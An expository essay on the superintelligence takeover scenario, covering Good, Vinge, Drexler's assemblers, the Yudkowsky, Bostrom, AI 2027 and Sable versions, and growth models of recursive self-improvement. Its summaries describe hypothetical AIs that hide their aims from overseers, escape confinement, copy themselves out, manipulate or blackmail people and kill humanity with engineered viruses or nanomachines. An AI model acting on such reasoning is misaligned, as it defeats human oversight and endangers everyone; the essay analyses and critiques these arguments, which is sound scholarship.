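# Self-improving AI and molecular nanotechnology in arguments about superintelligence: the scenario and its critics

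## What the scenario says and where it came from

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One well-known argument that such a system could end human life is a two-part story. First, an AI system improves itself until it is superintelligent. Then it uses its intelligence to gain physical power, by designing a pathogen or a microscopic machine that copies itself. The two parts began as separate ideas. The idea of a self-improving machine came from mathematicians and statisticians of the 1940s to 1960s, while that of the microscopic machine grew out of a physicist's 1959 lecture and an engineer's proposals in the 1980s.

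### The story

Versions of the scenario differ in detail, but the order of events is nearly always the same. A laboratory builds an AI system that is good at AI research and uses it to develop its successor. The successor is better at the research and builds a still better system, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement. It may be slow, but if it speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

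The system that comes out of the intelligence explosion has aims its makers did not intend. It can foresee that they would switch it off or retrain it if they found out, so it behaves well while they can still stop it. Meanwhile it looks for a way to act on the physical world. It might design a virus more contagious and more lethal than any natural one. Or it might turn to molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects by machines that position reactive molecules with atomic precision. The central device is the assembler, a proposed molecular machine of this kind that builds other structures, including copies of itself. Since the AI can't do the laboratory work itself, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make biological molecules to order, and gets someone to mix the products. The mixture forms crude molecular machines, these build better ones, and after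 a few rounds they produce assemblers that can copy themselves from ordinary raw materials.

By then the system has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. It can kill everyone before anyone organises a defence. It also no longer needs people to run power stations and chip factories, because assemblers, if they worked as the story requires, would replace the workers. A pathogen could kill people too, but it would leave the AI with nobody to run those plants.

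### The machine that designs better machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the self-improvement argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

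Good did not mean this mainly as a warning. His opening sentence, as reproduced on organism.earth, is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out this condition.

Others had similar ideas before Good, and he had made much of the argument earlier himself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann in 1949 on a critical level of complexity. Automata below that level can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build ones more complex than themselves, in a process that "can become explosive". Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people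 and take control. In a 1959 version of his argument, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

Good's 1965 argument is very short, and there is a gap in it where he writes "unquestionably". If a machine can design a better machine, that shows only that a better machine is possible. For an explosion, the improvement must also repeat many times, without the steps shrinking or slowing so much that progress stalls. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement", a term for which it cites the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001, for both fast and slow cases, including those where the gains soon taper off.

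Ord also lets the loop start much earlier than Good, whose machine surpasses everyone at everything before it designs its first successor. Ord includes cases where people still do almost all of the work and AI only helps, for example by writing code for new systems or finding a faster way to multiply matrices. Good did not consider whether such a partial loop could bring AI to the level where his scenario starts, and much of the present dispute is about development up to that point.

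Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, took a much darker view of the intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, whereas Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway process correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

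His case for speed rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, but people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. He thought the new era might arrive within a month or two of the first awakening, or within a day or two. The analogy works only where a simulation is accurate enough to replace real-world tests. The second part of the story depends on the same assumption, because in it an AI designs molecular machines with little or no chance to test them.

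Vinge was less certain than his abstract suggests. He wrote that if he were wrong, people would see hardware stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed for further progress. AI was also only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

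### Machines that place atoms

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture on small machines at Caltech, printed as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He began with small writing. The Encyclopaedia Britannica, shrunk 25,000 times, would fit on the head of a pin, with about 1,000 atoms still available for each dot in the illustrations. He then described how small machines might be manufactured. Remote-controlled hands at a quarter of normal size could make quarter-size tools and another set of hands at a sixteenth of normal size, and so on. If every set made ten copies, the number of machines would rise as their size fell. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would use less than 2 percent of the material in one full-size lathe. At the smallest scale, he could see no law of physics against arranging atoms one by one "within reason", a qualification he made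 because some arrangements are chemically unstable.

The lecture is famous now, but it drew little attention at the time, according to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*. Two decades later, K. Eric Drexler, then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, took up the goal but proposed building up from atoms instead of miniaturising from above. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that miniaturisation handles atoms in bulk and seems unable to reach complex atomic specifications. Living cells already build from the atoms up, so he proposed that engineers start with the cell's own tools, by designing new proteins, having bacteria make them, and letting them assemble themselves into machines. Those machines would then build a second generation from stiffer materials, which could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

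Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein folds, which was an obvious difficulty for Drexler's proposal. He replied that an engineer does not need to understand every protein, only to find some that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids allows about 10<sup>1300</sup> sequences. If only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, that would still leave 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from. In a 1988 note he cited a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch, although the prediction problem remained unsolved. That was a success for the first stage of his path, but it is little evidence for the last stage, in which protein machines build machines of a quite different kind. The abilities the scenario depends on come mostly from that last stage.

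The 1981 paper mentions "opportunities and dangers" only in passing. Drexler's 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, has a chapter on the dangers. By then he was calling the builder an assembler. Self-copying had also become central, because machines that copy themselves can grow from a microscopic start to industrial quantities. The chapter discusses replicating assemblers and thinking machines together, as threats to people and to life on Earth.

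Drexler has since revised part of this picture. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), he explained that he had first focused on self-replication because he started from a biological model, and that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replication. His later proposal is the nanofactory, a plant of desktop size or larger in which arrays of fixed molecular devices assemble products. However, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he expected that one nanofactory could make the parts of another. Fast multiplication therefore remains possible on his account, but without tiny free-living machines that feed on their surroundings. Popular versions of the AI story have mostly kept these machines.

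### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science introduced the word "nanotechnology" in 1974. *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* quotes his definition of it as the separation, consolidation and deformation of materials "by one atom or one molecule". Drexler's *Engines of Creation* made the word popular, and researchers working on simpler, nearer-term products soon adopted it. By 1992, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology history*, Drexler was using "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish his idea from theirs. Today, "nanotechnology" ordinarily means the materials science of very small structures and the fabrication of very small devices.

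Government money went to nanotechnology in the newer sense. The United States put billions of dollars into its National Nanotechnology Initiative. An essay in The New Atlantis reported that none of this research funding had so far gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had called for in 2006. The public, however, still feared Drexler's kind. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, is not a neutral source on the hostility that resulted. Its *From Nanotech to Zettatech* attributes some of that hostility to researchers who wanted to dissociate their work from promises and dangers they "neither understand nor plan to deliver".

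Because "nanotechnology" has two meanings, evidence about it is easy to misread. A new coating or a nanoparticle that carries a drug is nanotechnology in the current sense, but usually brings nobody closer to building an assembler. The lack of assemblers is also weaker evidence against them than it would be if a well-funded field had spent decades trying to build one. The narrower term, "molecular nanotechnology", has begun to broaden in meaning too. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, a 2020 chemistry paper, applies it to the hinges, rotors and switches that chemists now make out of single molecules, and credits Drexler with the concept of the assembler.

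### How the two ideas met

Each idea lacked something that the other could supply. Good's machine had no body. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good imagined it taking over by giving advice, which required no new chemistry. The machine recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, and selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots so that nobody can switch it off.

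No one was able to design Drexler's machines, and he warned twice in 1981 that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort the work would take. A superintelligence might do that work quickly, and assemblers would let it act in the physical world.

*Engines of Creation* had discussed AI and nanotechnology together, and Vinge did so again in 1993. He credited Drexler with "spectacular insight" into how far technology might go, but disagreed with him about safety. Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" to give the masters that would lead to escape. He also argued that rules strict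 enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. The AI in the scenario, which conceals its aims and talks somebody into helping it, closely resembles Vinge's prisoner.

Much of the scenario's later development took place among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. Their main forum in the 1990s was the extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. Muehlhauser says it hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public. Members agreed to keep its early messages private, so it is hard to establish who first described the whole scenario. Yudkowsky did the most to settle the scenario's form. In his writing of the 2000s, he made the self-improvement loop the centre of the argument and usually used the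 emailed DNA sequences to illustrate how a superintelligence could gain physical power fast. Many readers have taken this illustration as a forecast, though he did not offer it as one.

### Two kinds of objection

Some critics dispute individual steps. AI research may get harder faster than AI systems get better at it, in which case self-improvement would stall. Designing working molecular machinery may require a long series of experiments, however intelligent the designer. Chemistry may rule out assemblers altogether. The scenario requires every step, so the doubts compound. If each of five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario would have about a one in three chance. Defenders can answer that a failed step may have a substitute, such as robots or hired people in place of assemblers.

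Other critics grant that every step is possible but deny that the story is a good guide to risk. They argue that it may be one path among many and far from the likeliest, so people who plan around it neglect slower or duller ways of losing control. It may also lead readers who find self-copying molecular machines absurd to dismiss the danger from AI as well. Chemistry cannot settle this second dispute, because the story could be a distraction even if assemblers are feasible. People who think assemblers are impossible can still expect a superintelligence to take over by the sort of route that Good described in 1970.

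## How the argument is built in the published texts

Five texts contain the best-known versions of the scenario. Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote three of them, in 2008, 2022 and 2025. Bostrom published another in 2014, and a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published the fifth in 2025. The texts mostly agree on how the story ends, but they differ on how long it takes, what the AI builds, and how literally readers should take the details.

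### Yudkowsky's week

Yudkowsky (2008) published *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* as a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited on global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky (2006) had already set out the scenario in a draft dated 31 August 2006.

Yudkowsky argued in the chapter that an AI could rewrite the functions it thinks with, then use the improved ones for the next rewrite. People learn and practise, he argued, but they have never redesigned the brain that does the learning. He compared repeated self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, but keeps growing by itself if the average is slightly more than one. A small change in the AI could therefore set off a huge jump in ability. He thought sharp jumps were the most likely course, but he wanted safety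 plans that would still work if none came.

The AI then gains physical power in five steps:

1. It solves the protein-folding problem well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins will do particular jobs together.
2. It emails the sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertise delivery within 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
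4. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that works in water and takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky imagined that this would take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week, but the couriers would be no faster. With a 72-hour turnaround, there is time for two orders at most, so the proteins have to work almost on the first try.

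He wrote that this illustration was only something he had thought of himself, and that a mind with thousands of years to spend would probably find a better way. He defended the more general claim that an AI that wants to act on the world will look for "rapid infrastructure", his term for a means of changing things on a large scale at the AI's own speed, and will choose another path if one is blocked. He used molecular nanotechnology as his example because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts.

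Yudkowsky uses this illustration in the chapter in two ways. First, he uses it to test AI designs. He argues that engineers should assume the AI will have unlimited power, because a design that would do harm with such power is a bad design anyway. The story does not have to be probable for this purpose. Second, he uses it to support a strategy of making sure the first AI is safe. If the first system to cross some threshold can get nanotechnology within days, the future depends on that system. This strategy makes sense only if something like the story is reasonably likely.

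### Bostrom's superpowers and phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the sketch into a general account of how a machine might take power. He listed six abilities that would matter: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economically productive work. A system that greatly excels at one of these has what he called a cognitive superpower. The first is the most important, since a system that can raise its own intelligence can then acquire the other five. The AI therefore has to start out good at AI research but needs no initial talent for chemistry or persuasion.

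His takeover scenario has four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself, which at first depends on their help for most of the work.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. An intelligence explosion follows, and by the end of it the system has all six superpowers.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI works out a long-term plan, hides how able it has become and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it talks its way out or finds a security flaw.
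4. **Overt implementation.** Once it is strong enough to drop the secrecy, the AI carries out its plan openly, perhaps beginning with a strike that kills all humans.

Bostrom suggested that the AI could prepare its strike by spreading self-copying devices around the world, too thinly for anyone to detect. At a set time they would multiply and produce nerve gas or tiny robots that hunt people. He added that a machine with the relevant superpower could probably devise a more effective method. He also reproduced Yudkowsky's mail-order steps in a boxed passage, and considered takeovers that need no new technology, in which the AI manipulates politics and financial markets or hacks existing weapons. He thought such takeovers might be needlessly slow.

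Bostrom did not give the four phases a timetable. He called a takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence, slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. He considered a slow takeoff unlikely, partly based on a simple formula that divides the effort going into improvement by the difficulty of improving further. He warned in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and he used the takeover to illustrate that a superintelligence would have ways to win.

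### Diamondoid bacteria

The most quoted version is also the shortest. Yudkowsky posted it in 2022 in a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. The revised text, *AGI Ruin*, is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded. Nearly all of the list concerns the difficulty of giving an AI the right aims, and one item covers the takeover.

That item opens with the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with any reasonable channel to the outside world will have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power that does not depend on human infrastructure. The example follows the 2008 steps as far as the beaker, where the proteins form a first small factory. The factory then makes "diamondoid bacteria", which are bacteria-sized machines with a diamond-like carbon framework. They run on sunlight and copy themselves from the carbon,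 hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. Perhaps they join up into miniature rockets or jets to reach the jet stream, which carries them around the world. They enter people's blood, wait, and strike on a timer, so that everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Yudkowsky gives no timetable for the work leading up to the strike.

He had earlier called the story just something he thought of, but he now calls it his "lower-bound model" of how such a system would kill everyone, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least as well. His reason is that others have analysed in detail the minimum that nanotechnology could do. However, that analysis, mainly Drexler's, gives a lower bound on what physics allows, not on what a particular AI could build from proteins it ordered by post before anyone stopped it. Someone can accept all of Drexler's calculations and still doubt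 that the first superintelligence could build such machines in a week, or even in a decade.

Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He notes that this objection has become rarer since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and he takes this as a sign that events have favoured him. This is a fair reply to those critics, but the first step of his 2008 story required more than prediction, because the AI had to design new proteins that would work together as a machine.

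This version of the argument no longer requires recursive self-improvement. *AGI Ruin* lists several kinds of system dangerous enough to kill everyone. One can improve itself until it is able to build nanotechnology, but another is already clever enough to design the machines, get onto the internet and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. Yudkowsky still expects fast gains, and cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

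Yudkowsky also uses molecular machines in the list to argue that the safety problem is hard. He argues that whoever first builds a safe AI must use it for some act big enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His stand-in for such an act, which he says he does not advocate, is to release nanomachines that destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power required. An AI that could do it could also kill everyone, so he thinks a weak and harmless system will not solve the problem.

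### A forecast with dates

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a much longer version, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It is the only one of the five texts presented as a forecast. Kokotajlo and his coauthors call it their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people.

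In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents and uses each one in the research to develop the next. *AI 2027* measures the effect with a progress multiplier. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure covers all the work, including the time that experiments take to run. It reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together are equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Even so, the multiplier rises only to 4, because coding is just one part of the research and the other parts become bottlenecks.

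*AI 2027* describes where self-improvement would stop. Suppose that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year under human researchers. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns and physical limits set in. The intelligence explosion would use up the available improvements within weeks or months. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, though *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

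The story then splits into two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the "race" ending, an AI researcher called Agent-4 designs its successor to serve its own aims instead of OpenBrain's. Governments trust the successor and let it run a growing industry of robots and factories. Later the American and Chinese systems jointly design Consensus-1 to replace them both, and it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining people too much in the way and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, where they spread silently before they kill. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes that passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that only one side in the story has the new powers, and asks what would happen if the defenders had them too.

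*AI 2027* makes dated predictions that can be checked, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors have already revised them. In July 2025 they moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their median estimates had always been somewhat later. They had warned from the start that the scenario is much less firmly grounded after 2026, when AI itself begins to change the trends. They also do not regard the outcome as settled. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

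### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in September 2025. Its middle part follows Sable, a fictional AI owned by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable gains its decisive abilities when Galvanic runs it overnight on a vast number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. It hides its plans, gets copies of itself out of the company, acquires money and finds people to work for it. It does not make itself much smarter at once, because it can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its aims.

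Sable's weapon is an engineered virus that leaves people with cancer. Patients depend on AI for treatments, so society gives AI more and more computing power, and robots take over the work of those who have died. Sable becomes much more intelligent and develops more advanced technology only when people can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible scenario and expect real events to unfold differently. They are confident that the AI would win, much as one can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves.

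The diamondoid bacteria now appear in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say there that they deliberately chose a takeover in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom, but they still make the case for nanotechnology, at greater length than in any of the earlier texts. Living cells already contain molecular machines. Algae, for example, are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers should be able to do better than cells because evolution can only make small changes that are useful at every stage, and because it builds with protein, which they consider a weak material (though critics dispute that it is weak). They cite an estimate from Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* that artificial replicators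 could double every hour. Such machines could drift through the air until nearly everyone had inhaled one, then release a lethal dose of toxin at the same moment.

The argument so far is about what can exist. The supplement offers only a "best guess" that an early superintelligence could build the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that the task is mostly thinking, that an AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that the testing would not take very long. They state that the book's argument does not depend on this guess. But they also say the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence will find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, after which "humanity just loses".

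### The premises they share

With the details removed, the versions share an argument with six premises:

1. AI systems begin to do the research that produces better AI systems.
2. This process runs fast and takes them far beyond human ability.
3. The resulting system has aims that conflict with ours.
4. Its intellect lets it develop powerful new physical technology quickly.
5. It can make that technology before anyone notices and stops it.
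6. The technology is enough both to defeat humanity and to replace it, by doing the physical work on which the AI depends.

The table shows where each text gives reasons for a premise ("argues") and where it simply makes the premise part of the story ("assumes").

| Premise | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Bostrom, 2014 | *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | *AI 2027*, 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
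| 1. The loop starts | Argues | Argues | Does not need it | Argues in detail | Do not need it for the takeover |
| 2. It runs fast and far | Argues | Argues | Argues briefly, without the loop | Argues in detail | Assume one sudden jump |
| 3. Aims conflict | Argues | Argues | Argues in detail | Argues | Argue in detail |
| 4. New technology comes quickly | Argues briefly | Assumes | Argues briefly | Assumes, over years | Argue in the supplement |
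| 5. Nobody notices in time | Assumes | Argues for hidden aims, assumes hidden production | Assumes | Assumes, for the weapons only | Assume |
| 6. It defeats and replaces us | Argues briefly | Assumes | Assumes | Argues, with robots | Argue, with robots |

The texts give different kinds of reasons for the first two premises. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued from general principles at a time when no AI system did useful AI research. *AI 2027* extrapolates from real systems, so its numbers can be checked. The AlphaZero example in *AGI Ruin* is weaker support than it looks. A Go program can play millions of games in a perfect simulation, with an exact score at the end of each, while an AI researcher has to run experiments that take time and computing power and whose results are often hard to judge.

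On the third premise, the reasoning is much the same in all five texts. A system can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. In 2006, Yudkowsky distinguished what an AI could do from what it would do. He mocked the leap from one to the other as the "Giant Cheesecake" fallacy, which concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them the size of cities. His own argument did not depend on malice, since the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses for your atoms. The later texts add reasons based on how companies train AI today. In *AI 2027*, for example, training produces a system that tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, even when that differs from what is good.

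The nanotechnology versions of the argument depend mostly on the claim that intellect quickly yields technology. An AI usually learns a skill through an enormous number of attempts, and *AGI Ruin* points out that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology are not an option. The AI must therefore master molecular engineering with few trials, by applying what it has learned from other tasks. The living cells in the supplement show that remarkable molecular machines are possible, but they are no evidence that a designer could invent new ones quickly, since evolution took billions of years to produce them.

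The texts adequately explain why an AI would want to hide its plans, but none says much about whether it could hide a manufacturing effort, which involves suppliers, payments, deliveries and at least one person doing lab work. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the AI doesn't need secrecy because the work takes a week, which is too short for anyone to react. If the same work took two years of failed batches and repeat orders, he would need a separate argument that nobody would become suspicious.

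An essay from the research group AI Impacts distinguishes two claims in the sixth premise. It argues that making the other side lose a conflict is not enough to win it, because both sides can lose. If everyone on Earth died today, the AI would probably be doomed as well. Diamondoid bacteria would escape this objection only if they could also serve as the AI's industry, which is why Yudkowsky's general claim includes independence from human infrastructure.

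### From molecular machines to viruses and robots

| Text | How the AI becomes superhuman | How it wins | How long that takes | What the authors claim for the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | It rewrites its own code | Molecular nanotechnology | About a week | Illustration |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A seed AI improves itself | Self-copying weapons, biological or molecular | No timetable | Illustration of a general pattern |
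| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Any route will do | Diamondoid bacteria | No timetable; deaths within one second | Lower bound |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Thousands of copies do a company's research | Robot industry, then biological weapons | About two and a half years | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | One very large run | Engineered virus, then robots | Long enough for a pandemic and its aftermath | One possible path |

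Between 2008 and 2025 the physical part of the scenario became slower and more ordinary. The two latest versions use viruses and robots, which already exist in some form, while the earlier ones relied on machines that nobody has built. This makes the scenario easier to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately left out atom-by-atom manufacturing because a superintelligence would not need so large an advantage. They still believe in such manufacturing, and write in the supplement that a superintelligence probably will have an overwhelming technological advantage.

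A virus, however, can't take over the work of the people it kills, so both of the 2025 stories also need a robot workforce. Building enough robots takes years, and an AI can't build millions of them in secret, so in both stories people cooperate with it. In *AI 2027* governments welcome the factories because they trust the AI and fear falling behind a rival country, while in the Sable story a sick population needs the AI's help. These versions assume less about what chemistry can do than the 2008 chapter did, but they require people to go on trusting an AI, or depending on it, for much longer than a week.

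## The mathematics of the self-improvement loop

Bostrom's formula for the speed of a takeoff divides optimisation power, his term for the effort that goes into improving a system, by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, wrote it as an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence, I, changes over time. Suppose the system itself supplies nearly all the effort, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month. But if R also grows in proportion to I, the two effects cancel. Intelligence then grows linearly, by the same amount every month, and there is no intelligence explosion.

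Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, as Benthall points out. Without them, R is whatever number makes the equation balance, so one can attribute any slowdown in progress to higher recalcitrance and any speedup to lower recalcitrance. The formula can therefore describe any course of events after the fact, but it could predict one only if someone measured effort and recalcitrance independently of the progress they are supposed to explain.

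The choice of scale for intelligence causes a further problem, as Ord illustrates with chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, which gives the odds that one player beats another, and on that basic scale the same programs have improved exponentially. If the effort to improve them had been constant, their recalcitrance would have been constant on the Elo scale but falling on the basic one.

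### One equation, three kinds of growth

Later models mostly replace intelligence with something easier to measure, the efficiency of AI software. Call it A. If new software does the same work with half the computing power, A has doubled. The simplest model of the feedback loop is

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

where k sets the overall pace and p is the growth exponent. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the one before, so everything depends on whether p is below, at or above 1.

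When p is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and A passes every finite value before a particular date. Mathematicians call that date a singularity, and growth of this form is hyperbolic.

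In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to show where the threshold comes from. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same hardware can run two AIs. If each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and the four AIs that result need four and a half months to write the next eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

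Now suppose each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and all of them together take 8 months. Research gets harder in both versions, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers required grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and slows down if it grows by more.

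### Where the exponent comes from

To connect p with things that economists can estimate, most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress if λ were 1, but at 0.6 it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. At 0.4, every doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a fixed team can achieve by about a quarter.

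With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find, the exponent is below 1 and progress slows down. Jones argued that modern economies have progressed steadily because the number of researchers has kept growing. Ord also describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer traced human population over the last million years and found that its growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer modelled this as a feedback between population and technology, and his equations gave hyperbolic growth.

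AI could close the same loop much faster, since a company can add AI researchers without waiting for anyone to grow up. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With C held fixed, this reduces to the simple equation with p = 1 + λ − β. An improvement in efficiency makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers the exponent by β, but it also enlarges the workforce, which raises the exponent by λ. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

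*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that models of Jones's type also generally produce explosive growth in a whole economy once its output can be reinvested in more labour. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in a more general way. They add up the strengths of all the paths by which better algorithms affect the discovery of still better ones. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself. The model above has two such paths, with strengths 1 − β and λ. The paper's rough calculation from present data puts the total below 1 but rising.

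The substitution L = CA assumes that people no longer contribute to the research and that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research labour. The first assumption describes full automation, so the equation does not cover the years in which people and AI systems share the work. The second leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which more efficient AI researchers do not supply.

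### Two numbers called r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, called p here. Most of the economic literature uses it for the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure these returns, defines r as λ/β, and Forethought uses r in the same sense.

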